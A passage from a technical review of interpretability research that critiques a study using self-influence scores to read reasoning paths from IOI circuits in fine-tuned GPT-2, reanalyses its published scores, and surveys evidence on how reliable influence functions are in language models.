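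Before looking for circuits, they fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on the same sentences. They do not explain why, or report how long they trained it or how accurate it became. Fine-tuning makes the sentences training examples, which self-influence is defined for, but it also changes the model that Wang and colleagues studied. The fine-tuned model may have memorised some of the sentences, and its heads may have changed roles.

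The rest of the set-up follows Hanna and colleagues. The graph has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the logits) and 32,491 edges. Zhang and colleagues used the greedy search to build circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges for each of the three methods. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, this search starts with only the logits. At each step it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, so every node it adds has a route to the output.

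### Two accounts of faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues write that all three methods found circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, which would be about 325 to 650 edges. In the same passage, they report that EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL reach a faithfulness above 0.8 with about 800 edges (2.5% of the total), while EAP "peaks below 0.6".

The two statements contradict each other for EAP, since a method that never reaches 0.6 can't have produced a circuit at 0.85. They are hard to reconcile for the other two methods. Faithfulness doesn't have to rise steadily as edges are added, but it would be odd to describe the circuits as exceeding 0.8 at 800 edges if they had already reached 0.85 by 650. The more specific figures are probably more reliable. The 1–2% and 85% match the goal that Hanna and colleagues set for their own study, and Zhang and colleagues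 may have carried it over as if it were a result.

Zhang and colleagues' figures for the fine-tuned model also differ from those for the original model. Hanna and colleagues, using the logit difference as the metric, found that EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 on IOI, while circuits chosen by actual patching quickly passed 0.8. In their data, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, so a faithfulness of 0.6 corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.3. In the fine-tuned model, EAP-IG also passed 0.8. Fine-tuning may have made the task's circuit easier to find, but this is only a guess because Zhang and colleagues did not run the same analysis on the original model.

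### Which heads did the methods find?

Zhang and colleagues list the nodes in their 100-edge circuits, which contain about 0.3% of all edges. The table compares these lists with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand, a comparison Zhang and colleagues do not make.

| Class in the known circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-IG-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token (3 heads) | 0.1, 0.10 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.1, 3.0 |
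| Previous token (2) | None | None | None |
| Induction (4) | None | 5.5, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition (4) | 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover (3) | None | None | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover (2) | None | None | 10.7 |
| Backup name mover (8) | 11.2 | 10.2, 11.2 | 10.2, 10.6, 11.2 |
| Heads outside the known circuit | 9.3, 9.4, 11.3 | 6.0, 8.3, 9.3, 11.6 | 7.1, 9.3, 11.3, 11.6 |
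| MLPs | 0, 4, 9, 10, 11 | All except 6 | 0, 1, 4, 8 |

EAP-IG-KL matches the known circuit best, with 15 of its 19 heads on Wang and colleagues' list. Nineteen heads picked at random would include three or four from the list. EAP-IG has 12 of 16 and EAP has 4 of 7. EAP-IG includes all four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but none of the three name movers. Many of its few edges seem to go to MLPs instead.

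The missing heads appear in EAP-IG's larger circuits. Two of the name movers are present at 200 edges and all three at 300. EAP adds the other S-inhibition heads at 200 edges, but none of its listed circuits up to 500 edges includes a name mover. At 1,000 edges, its circuit includes name mover 10.0 but not 9.6 or 9.9. These omissions could partly explain EAP's low faithfulness.

These results are surprising because in Syed and colleagues' tests on the original model, EAP picked out edges from the name movers but not from the S-inhibition heads. Fine-tuning might have reduced the name movers' role, but that would not explain why EAP-IG-KL selects all three with only 100 edges, unless the change of metric matters. Patching the name movers in the fine-tuned model would show whether it still relies on them.

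Head 9.3 is in all three circuits but not in the known IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues may have missed it, it may have become important during fine-tuning, or its inclusion may be due to an error in the gradient estimates. The overlap with the known circuit also doesn't show that the three circuits reproduce the model's behavior. In the original model, Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the known circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%.

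Zhang and colleagues focus instead on the nodes' layers, and conclude that all three methods find nodes mainly in the first layer and the last few. This fits EAP's 100-edge circuit, where 10 of the 12 heads and MLPs are in layer 0 or layers 9 to 11. It fits EAP-IG's circuit less well, since 12 of its 27 heads and MLPs are in layers 5 to 8. EAP-IG-KL's circuit is mostly in the second half of the model, with 16 of its 23 heads and MLPs in layers 7 to 11.

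### The reported reasoning path

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the inferred thought process with the sentence "Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Amy gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Christina". They describe three steps, which they say all three methods share:

- In the early layers, the model identifies the key entities, "Christina" and "Amy".
- In the middle layers, it interprets the verb "gave" and works out that Amy is the one giving something to another person.
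- In the final layers, it combines this information, concludes that Amy is the subject and infers the likely recipient.

As evidence, they cite token scores such as the high one for "Christina" in the first layer. They argue that the path is hierarchical and resembles the steps a person would take.

This account is quite different from Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm, which doesn't use the verb. It is closer to the rival rule of naming whoever isn't giving, and both rules predict "Christina" here.

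Zhang and colleagues' own circuits give some reason to doubt their account. The EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL circuits contain duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads, which in the original model detect the repeated name and pass on its position, but the reported path doesn't include repetition. The heads might do something else after fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues did not test what any of them does. They also did not test the path by changing the verb or by altering the model's activations at "gave".

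They also attribute a different style of reasoning to each method. They say EAP's emphasis on the final layers leads to faster decisions but may miss subtle context, while EAP-IG puts more emphasis on the middle layers, where the model refines the relationships between words. They consider EAP-IG-KL the most balanced and therefore the best suited to complex reasoning.

These descriptions confuse the model with the methods for studying it. All three methods analysed the same fine-tuned GPT-2, which runs through the same twelve layers whichever edges a researcher later selects, so EAP's circuits can't make it reach an answer faster. A different circuit changes a layer's score because it changes which weights enter the formula. The differences could show where each method's estimates are weak, or that the model has several partly redundant routes to the answer. Zhang and colleagues would have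 needed to test the methods on a harder task than IOI to support the claim about complex reasoning.

### Stated limitations and code

Zhang and colleagues name three limitations. They worked mainly with GPT-2, so the results may not carry over to larger models or other architectures. Self-influence takes a lot of computation, which could make it hard to apply to more complex models. They also studied only one task. They do not list the link between a token's score and the model's reasoning as a limitation.

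The paper by Zhang and colleagues contains no link to code, and its publisher's page offers only a PDF. It is unclear whether anyone has replicated the study. The first stage would be fairly easy to repeat because Hanna and colleagues released their implementation of EAP-IG, but a replicator would have to fine-tune GPT-2 without knowing the original settings. The second stage would also require choosing a loss for each token, a Hessian, a scaling constant and the number of terms in the series, any of which could change the scores.

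## Do the published scores support the reasoning path read from them?

Zhang and colleagues printed token scores for three of their 1,000 sentences and wrote that the other results are similar. The reanalysis below uses only those published scores.

Zhang and colleagues' main example is "Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Amy gave a ring to". They say the model identifies the names in the early layers, interprets "gave" in the middle layers and combines this information in the final layers. If self-influence tracks this process, different tokens should have high scores in different layers. As evidence, they cite the high score for "Christina" in layer 0 and write that "gave" and "Amy" gain influence in the final layers. The table gives some of the EAP scores for this example.

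| Token | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | 0.585 | 0.056 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.469 |
| Christina | 1.834 | 0.052 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.431 |
| Amy (first) | 0.906 | 0.055 | 0.132 | 0.149 | 0.438 |
| went | 0.562 | 0.062 | 0.165 | 0.196 | 0.501 |
| Amy (second) | 0.906 | 0.055 | 0.132 | 0.149 | 0.438 |
| gave | 0.553 | 0.062 | 0.160 | 0.187 | 0.499 |

Every printed score is positive, so a higher score presumably means that training could do more to improve the model's fit.

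### Both mentions of "Amy" get the same scores

The two "Amy" rows match to three decimal places in all 12 layers, under all three circuit-finding methods. The same is true of the two "Jose" rows and the two "to" rows for another sentence, which begins "When Anthony and Jose got a drink at the restaurant" and ends with "Jose decided to give it to". In the third sentence, about Danielle and Andrew, the two "Andrew" rows differ in only two places, both under EAP: 0.480 against 0.489, and 1456 against 1.456. The 1456 must be missing its decimal point.

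This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because scores computed separately for the two mentions of "Amy" would almost certainly differ somewhere. The mentions have different positional embeddings, only the second can attend to the first, and the model predicts them from different contexts.

The known circuit depends on this distinction, because it uses the second mention (S2) to locate the first (S1) and steers the name movers away from that position. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), uses Wang and colleagues' formula, which gives position more weight than the name, as its causal model of the task. The reported path contains no step for detecting a repeated name, but these tables could not have revealed one, because their scores are the same for S1 and S2.

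The scores for the end of the sentence have a similar problem. The table for the Christina sentence stops at "gave", so it has no score for the final "to" (END), where the model produces its answer. In the Anthony sentence, END has the same scores as the "to" after "decided". Only the Danielle sentence has a separate score for END, which is the highest of any token in layers 1 to 7 under EAP. But the "to" in "went to the restaurant" also scores near the top in the middle layers of the Christina sentence, so the high scores may depend more on the word "to" than on the END position.

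Zhang and colleagues do not explain the identical rows. Their program may have stored each score under the token's text, so that a later mention overwrote an earlier one, or it may have averaged the mentions. It seems less likely that the program scored each token outside its sentence, because the same word gets different scores in different sentences. For example, "restaurant" scores 0.797 in layer 0 of the Christina sentence and 0.712 in the Anthony sentence, though different circuits or Hessians could also explain this difference. Reading the code would show how the program computed the scores.

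### The order of the tokens barely changes after the first layers

In the Anthony sentence, "Anthony" and "Jose" have the two lowest EAP scores in every layer from 1 to 11, and "decided" has or ties for the highest score in eight of those eleven layers. The rank correlation between the scores in layers 2 and 11 is about 0.95, where 1 would mean the tokens were in the same order. Between layers 0 and 11 it is close to zero. The scores therefore follow one pattern in layer 0 and another in most of the rest of the model, with no sign of three stages.

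The result for the Christina sentence is similar. GPT-2 is supposed to interpret the verb in the middle of the model, at layer 5, and draw its conclusion at layer 11. The scores at these two layers have a rank correlation of about 0.93.

In layer 11, "Christina" has the lowest score and "Amy" the second lowest, below the comma and the full stop. The score for "Amy" rises from 0.055 in layer 2 to 0.438 in layer 11, but the comma's rises from 0.056 to 0.469. Under EAP, "Christina" has the lowest score, or ties for it, in eight of the twelve layers, although a figure caption in the paper describes "Christina", "Amy" and "gave" as having consistently high self-influence.

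The scores for "gave" fit the account better, since they are among the highest in the middle layers. But "went" scores higher than "gave" in layers 4, 5 and 7 under EAP, and in all of layers 4 to 7 under the other two methods, even though who went to the restaurant doesn't determine who receives the ring.

The token "went" has a role in the known circuit because it comes right after S1, where the previous token heads record that the preceding word was "Amy". If this role explained its high score, "got" should score high for the same reason in the Anthony sentence, but "got" scores below "decided" in every layer. Verbs may tend to get high scores in these layers regardless of their role in the circuit.

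The word "gave" also cannot be essential to the task as a whole. Zhang and colleagues list a prompt that doesn't involve giving, for which the right answer is "Sean": "Then, Sean and Vanessa had a long argument, and afterwards Vanessa said to".

The known circuit has no step that uses the verb, but this is weaker evidence against such a step than it seems. When Wang and colleagues ablated a head, they replaced its output with an average over sentences made from the same template to preserve grammatical information, so any contribution that depends only on the template's verb would have survived. They also left the MLPs unexplained. GPT-2 might, for instance, use "gave" to predict that a person's name comes next without using it to choose between the two names.

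### The methods do not differ as described

Zhang and colleagues' scores for the Christina sentence don't show the pattern they describe, in which EAP concentrates self-influence in the final layers while EAP-IG and especially EAP-IG-KL distribute it more evenly. In layers 10 and 11, each token's score is the same under all three methods. In layers 8 and 9, the score for "Amy" is also the same under EAP and EAP-IG-KL.

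If anything, the pattern is the reverse. In the Christina sentence, every token scores highest in layer 0 under EAP, while six of the eleven distinct tokens score highest in layer 11 under EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL. In the other two sentences, every token scores highest in layer 4 under EAP and in layer 2 under EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL.

The identical scores also make it unclear which circuits the tables describe, since Zhang and colleagues do not state how many edges these circuits have. The tables contain EAP scores for layers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, but EAP selects no heads or MLPs in those layers in their 100-edge circuit. The first listed EAP circuit with any component in layer 2 has 400 edges. The three methods do not all select the same components in layer 11 at any listed size, although their scores there are identical for the Christina sentence.

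### Scores that jump 45-fold

The scores can vary greatly in size between methods. The comma is a useful example because it appears in all three sentences and should matter little to the answer.

| Sentence and layer | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-IG-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina, layer 2 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Danielle, layer 2 | 0.055 | 2.505 | 2.505 |
| Anthony, layer 2 | 0.052 | 2.364 | 2.364 |
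| Christina, layer 4 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Danielle, layer 4 | 1.507 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Anthony, layer 4 | 1.408 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The other tokens' scores jump along with the comma's. In layer 2 of the Anthony sentence, the scores range from 0.049 to 0.061 under EAP and from 2.2 to 2.8 under EAP-IG, and every token's EAP-IG score is 44 to 46 times its EAP score. The model and the sentence are the same for both methods, so the jump must come from the choice of weights or from the way the scores were computed.

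If the Hessian is positive definite and the program inverts it exactly, including more weights can't lower the score, because it only gives training more ways to reduce the loss. In layer 2, the listed EAP circuits contain at most the MLP, while the larger EAP-IG circuits contain the MLP and one or two heads, so the choice of weights could explain a higher EAP-IG score. But heads are so much smaller than MLPs that adding one or two seems unlikely to multiply every token's score by nearly the same number.

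The layer 4 scores are harder to explain. At every listed size, the EAP-IG circuit includes all the components that EAP selects in layer 4, so the EAP scores should be no higher than the EAP-IG scores. For the Danielle and Anthony sentences, they are 11 to 13 times higher. If the tables are based on the listed circuits, the choice of weights can't explain this. The tables may use other circuits, because the printed algorithm searches for a circuit using a single sentence and might find a different one each time.

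A more natural explanation for a factor that all the tokens share is that the printed algorithm scales large Hessians by a constant *c* without correcting for it afterward. Suppose a layer has one weight, a gradient of 0.2 and a curvature of 0.9. Its score is 0.04 / 0.9, or about 0.044. If the curvature were 1.1, the score should fall to 0.036. But 1.1 is above the algorithm's limit of 1, so the algorithm would multiply the Hessian by *c*. With *c* = 1/45, the uncorrected score would be 1.64, about 37 times the score at a curvature of 0.9.

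This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't fit perfectly. A single value of *c* should produce jumps of roughly the same size, but the jumps in layers 2 and 4 are quite different. Zhang and colleagues may have stopped the series for the inverse Hessian after too few terms, or used different constants in different layers. Whatever the cause, the printed scores can be used to compare tokens within one layer under one method, but they can't safely be compared across layers, as claims such as "Amy" gaining influence in the final layers require.

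### What fine-tuning may have changed

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 first, so their model might have learned a different algorithm from the one Wang and colleagues found. If it did, the known circuit would be the wrong standard of comparison.

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). At several points during the fine-tuning, they searched for the circuit again using path patching, as in the original study.

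| Epochs | Model's logit difference | New circuit's logit difference | New circuit's lead over the original heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

Before training, the model gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The ratio rose to more than 500 after one epoch and about 100,000 after three.

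Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened the existing heads' functions and added new heads with the same functions to the circuit. Head 10.10, a backup name mover in the original model, began acting as an ordinary name mover. The negative name movers, which lower the correct answer's logit, also became stronger. The original 26 heads still accounted for about 80% of the new circuit's logit difference after one epoch and after three. These results suggest that a fine-tuned GPT-2 still relies on detecting the repeated name.

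That inference depends on what the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they trained only on clean sentences or also on the corrupted ones. Their dataset lists "Danielle" as the target even for the "corrupted hard" version, in which Danielle gives the computer. Training on such targets would teach the model to output the repeated name.

Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sentences such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark", and separately on sentences that ended with a random name. In both cases they traced the resulting damage to changes in the heads of the original circuit. After training on random names, the name mover heads could no longer copy the right name. The high faithfulness that Zhang and colleagues report for the EAP-IG circuits doesn't rule out such damage, because faithfulness only compares a circuit with the model it came from.

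Fine-tuning also affects self-influence directly. If the score uses the loss on the final answer, and training raises the right name's probability from 49% to 99%, the size of the gradient with respect to that name's logit falls from 0.51 to 0.01. Self-influence depends on the square of the gradient, so with everything else unchanged, the score would fall by a factor of about 2,600. It would then be a much better measure of how long the model was trained than of how it chooses the name.

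### A case for the method as a source of hypotheses

The best defence of SICAF is that researchers could use it to choose what to test. Once researchers have a circuit, they can score every token in every layer without designing a new corrupted prompt for each hypothesis. An exploratory tool can be useful even if many of its suggestions are wrong, as long as enough of them pass a later causal test.

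Some of the pattern in the scores repeats. In layer 0, the first name has the highest score in eight of the nine combinations of sentence and method. The exception is "Danielle" under EAP, which scores 0.163 in layer 0 and 0.047 in layer 1, far below every other token. Both numbers may be misprints. If they were ten times larger, "Danielle" would have the highest score in layer 0 and score just below the other tokens in layer 1. Names also score lowest in layer 1 in the Anthony sentence under EAP.

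The meaning of the layer 0 result is unclear. In all three sentences, the first name is also the right answer and the only name that occurs once. It is also hard to predict, because almost any name could appear there, and self-influence tends to be high for tokens that a model predicts badly. The second name does not stand out consistently. "Amy" has the second-highest score in layer 0 of its sentence, but "Andrew" scores below most other tokens in its sentence.

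Swapping the first two names would separate some of these explanations. In "Then, Amy and Christina went to the restaurant. Amy gave a ring to", the answer is still "Christina", but the first name is now the repeated one. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compared GPT-2's circuits for two prompts that differ in this way. Both circuits largely agreed with the one earlier researchers had found, but they differed subtly from each other. Averaging over both orders could hide such differences, so it would be best to report each order's scores separately.

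### Controls that would test the claim

The first control is to score each token position separately, which researchers could do by splitting the gradient of the final answer's loss by position. The circuit search should also keep positions separate. Standard EAP sums an edge's effects over all positions. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes a simple change that skips this sum and scores every edge at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) develops the idea further and reports more faithful circuits than methods that ignore position find.

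With separate positions, the two accounts of GPT-2 predict that the important computation happens in different places. Their predictions for the Christina sentence are roughly as follows.

| Position | Known circuit | Path reported from self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| "went" (after S1) | Layers 2 to 4 | No role |
| Second "Amy" (S2) | Layers 0 to 6 | Early layers, as a name |
| "gave" | No role found | Middle layers |
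| Final "to" (END) | Layers 7 to 11 | Not stated |

The second control is to repeat the calculation with random circuits that have the same number of heads and MLPs in each layer as the real circuit, since a single MLP can outweigh all the heads in its layer. If "Christina" ranks first in layer 0 for nearly all of the random circuits, the result has little to do with the IOI circuit. The ranking may depend little on the circuit, since EAP and EAP-IG already give very different scores in layer 2 of the Anthony sentence but rank the tokens in almost the same order.

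Researchers should run the same analysis on the original GPT-2 and on the fine-tuned model, using the same sentences and settings. If the scores change a lot, they can check whether the heads changed too. Chhabra and colleagues did such a check by inserting the attention patterns of heads in the fine-tuned model into the original one. The logit difference rose, which showed that fine-tuning had improved where those heads attend. If self-influence changes a lot but the heads show no such change, that would suggest the scores reflect the fit to the training data.

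The most important control is to patch the tokens that score high and see whether the answer changes. If self-influence identifies the tokens the model uses, patching "went" or "gave" in the middle layers should reduce the logit difference more than patching the comma. Researchers could do this for every token and layer in several hundred sentences, then calculate how well the scores predict the effects. They should also compare self-influence with simpler predictors, such as the loss on each token.

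The right corrupted prompt depends on which token is being tested. Replacing the second "Amy" with "Nicholas" changes nothing at earlier positions, because GPT-2 only attends backwards, so patching "Christina" or "went" from that prompt would have no effect, regardless of how the model uses them. To test those positions, the corrupted prompt needs different names from the start, as in the three-name sentences of Wang and colleagues. To test "gave", it needs a different verb and the same names.

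The verb test would be the most direct check on the reported path. If patching "gave" in the middle layers hardly changes the logit difference between the two names, while patching S2 reverses or removes it, the middle step of the path is wrong for these sentences. If patching "gave" does change the logit difference, the known circuit is incomplete, and self-influence will have helped reveal the gap.

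## How reliable are influence functions in language models, and what have they shown about reasoning?

The most direct way to check an influence function is to delete a training example, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, did this for networks of increasing size. The predictions were good for small, shallow networks and often poor for deeper ones.

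Basu and colleagues first tested influence functions on Iris, a set of flower measurements small enough that they could use a tiny network and compute its exact Hessian. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. In a separate test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. A crude approximation of the inverse Hessian can't explain these drops, because the Hessian was exact.

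They then tested image classifiers. For each network, they picked the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and checked the influence-function predictions for the 40 training images with the most influence on each. The table gives the rank correlations for networks with weight decay.

| Network | Handwritten digits, highest-loss image | Handwritten digits, median image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median image |
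|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small CNN has only 2,600 parameters, the same as the deep network on which Koh and Liang had reported success.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the standard of comparison was unreliable here too. Basu and colleagues measured the "true" effect of an image by training the network for two more epochs without it. When they trained for two more epochs with every image included, the loss on one of their two test images still fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues also re-examined the procedures for validating influence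 functions in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), and described the cause of the fragility as still unclear.

### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a question other than "what would happen if we retrained?" They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

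- **Starting point.** Retraining from scratch may lead to a different solution, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the trained weights.
- **Damping.** The damping constant λ penalises movement away from those weights.
- **Unfinished training.** Retraining a network that had not reached a minimum mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
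- **Solver.** In practice, programs only approximate the inverse Hessian.

Bae and colleagues count linearisation and the solver as errors. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training instead change what the formula is estimating. They call this other quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For an example *z*, it is the set of parameters θ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

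where $\hat\theta$ now stands for the trained parameters, whether or not they are at a minimum. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. *D* is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss. For a language model it is the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities. The middle term rewards a worse fit to *z*, and ε = 1/*n* corresponds to deleting *z*. The last term keeps the weights close to where they were. In plain terms, the PBRF is what you get by making a trained model unlearn one example while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

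The four-point regression shows how far this can be from retraining. Suppose training stopped at a slope of 1, short of the best value of 1.083. The table compares the slopes that result from removing each example, without damping.

| Example removed | Retraining to the new minimum | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1, *y* = 1 (either copy) | 1.091 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = 2 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
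| *x* = 3, *y* = 3 | 1.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Retraining without the badly fitted example (1, 2) shows no effect, because finishing the training raises the slope by exactly as much as the deletion lowers it. The PBRF leaves out the extra training, so it shows how that example affects the slope. However, it gives no effect for (3, 3), which the unfinished model happens to fit perfectly. In a fully trained model, (3, 3) has the largest true effect, so the PBRF misses a real dependence on the data.

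Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks. For a small MLP on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the effects of retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the trained weights, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For the deeper ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Rankings sometimes agreed less well, as with LeNet, whose rank correlation with the PBRF was 0.52 although its ordinary correlation was 0.93. In two-layer transformer language models, unfinished training was the largest source of mismatch between the influence estimates and retraining.

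Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that influence functions would be its first-order approximation. High agreement between the two therefore shows that the approximation is numerically sound, which is a good answer to the claim that the calculation itself breaks down in deep networks. It is a weaker defence of the scores' usefulness, which depends on whether the PBRF is relevant to a given application. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples.

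Later work has mostly accepted this reinterpretation. Grosse and colleagues adopted it for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF rather than against retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an interpretability survey, says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as an alternative.

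For self-influence, the PBRF measures how much worse a model could fit a sentence while keeping its other predictions nearly the same, so it is a reasonable indicator of how specific the model's fit is to that sentence.

### Do high-scoring sentences have the right content?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models for which they knew, at least roughly, which training sentences should matter.

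1. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexives ("himself", "herself"), and searched the training corpus for sentences with it.
2. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the other model got wrong.
3. They ranked training sentences by influence on those items and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

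The models used the GPT-2 small or medium architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Most test items came in pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one.

The results varied a lot by property. With the best method, the share of the top ten sentences that had the property reached 86% for quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars"), 51% for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, it reached 35% for a model trained on mixed public-domain text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

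BM25, a plain keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives. This is unsurprising, since a search for "himself" finds sentences containing "himself", but it shows that a much simpler tool can outperform a compute-intensive influence calculation. BM25 tied with the best influence method on the questions and did worse on everything else.

Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The method also favours very short texts because it scales every gradient to the same length, and 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

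Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions do find relevant training data on average, but that the share and kind of relevance depend on the property, the method and the size of the model. The results for facts deserve less weight because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 attributable facts for one model and 261 for the other. The researchers also used a single random seed for each training budget.

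Their design can't show whether a ranking's top ten sentences made any difference, because whether a sentence contains a reflexive doesn't determine how much the model learned about reflexives from it.

### What happens when researchers remove those sentences?

Dai and colleagues tested this by retraining models with 67 million parameters, using 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contain it, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus). They retrained from the same initial weights, with the remaining data in the same order.

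Removing the influential sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on unseen test pairs more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five starting models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by keyword search also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on other phenomena by 0.3.

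For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 of the sentences that directly contain the phenomenon. Accuracy fell less than when they removed the influential indirect sentences. The comparison favours the indirect sentences, because those had the highest influence scores while the direct ones were a random sample.

This evidence is stronger than the correlations of Basu and colleagues might suggest, but the two tests are very different. Predicting the effect of one image requires accurately estimating a change so small that noise can hide it. Dai and colleagues' test required only that the top 60,000 sentences matter more, as a group, than others. They caution that their result doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. The largest drops also tended to occur where the model had barely learned the phenomenon. On one type of question, its accuracy was only 31%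 before they removed anything.

Such checks are expensive. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models and used about 5,700 GPU-hours, for models about half the size of GPT-2 small.

### Where does a model's reasoning ability come from?

Researchers usually use influence functions to connect a model's behaviour with its training documents. Grosse and colleagues were the first to do this for large language models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the influence scores in that work seemed to depend more on surface features of the text than on its meaning. But Dai and colleagues note that in those 2023 results, the influential texts for larger models shared fewer words with the query, which suggests that larger models draw on more abstract similarities.

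Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied influence functions to reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They concluded that procedural knowledge from pretraining, meaning knowledge of how to do something, drives the models' reasoning. For example, a document that works through the slope of a line between two points could help a model find other slopes, even if it never mentions the numbers in the question. A model that had only memorised answers would need documents containing those answers.

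If influence functions can separate these two cases, they offer evidence about reasoning that circuit analysis can't provide. But it would be unwise to rely on them alone. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for factual questions in the same study, documents supporting the fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. If the method often ranks supporting documents low when the model is recalling a fact, then failing to find an answer in the top documents is weak evidence that the model isn't recalling it. They also object that studies of this kind, unlike their own work with filtered corpora, have not isolated the property being traced.

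Even a reliable influence result would only identify the training data behind an ability. Two models could learn arithmetic from the same worked examples and still use different internal steps to add the same two numbers. To connect training data with those steps, the influence calculation has to estimate the data's effect on a quantity computed inside the model.

### Tracing one attention head to its training data

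In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) supply such a target by replacing the loss on a test sentence with a measure of what one component does. They then look for the training examples that pushed the component towards doing it. They focus on previous token heads and induction heads, two of the classes of attention head in the IOI circuit.

For a previous token head, the measure is the average attention from each position *t* to the position before it, over *M* sequences of *T* random tokens:

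$$f_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} A_{t,\,t-1}\big(x^{(m)}\big)$$

Random tokens ensure that the head gets credit for attending to a position and not to particular words. The calculation uses only the head's query and key weights, θ<sub>*h*</sub>, because the measure depends only on attention. The influence of a training example *z* on the head is then

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_h} f_{\text{prev}}^\top\, H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

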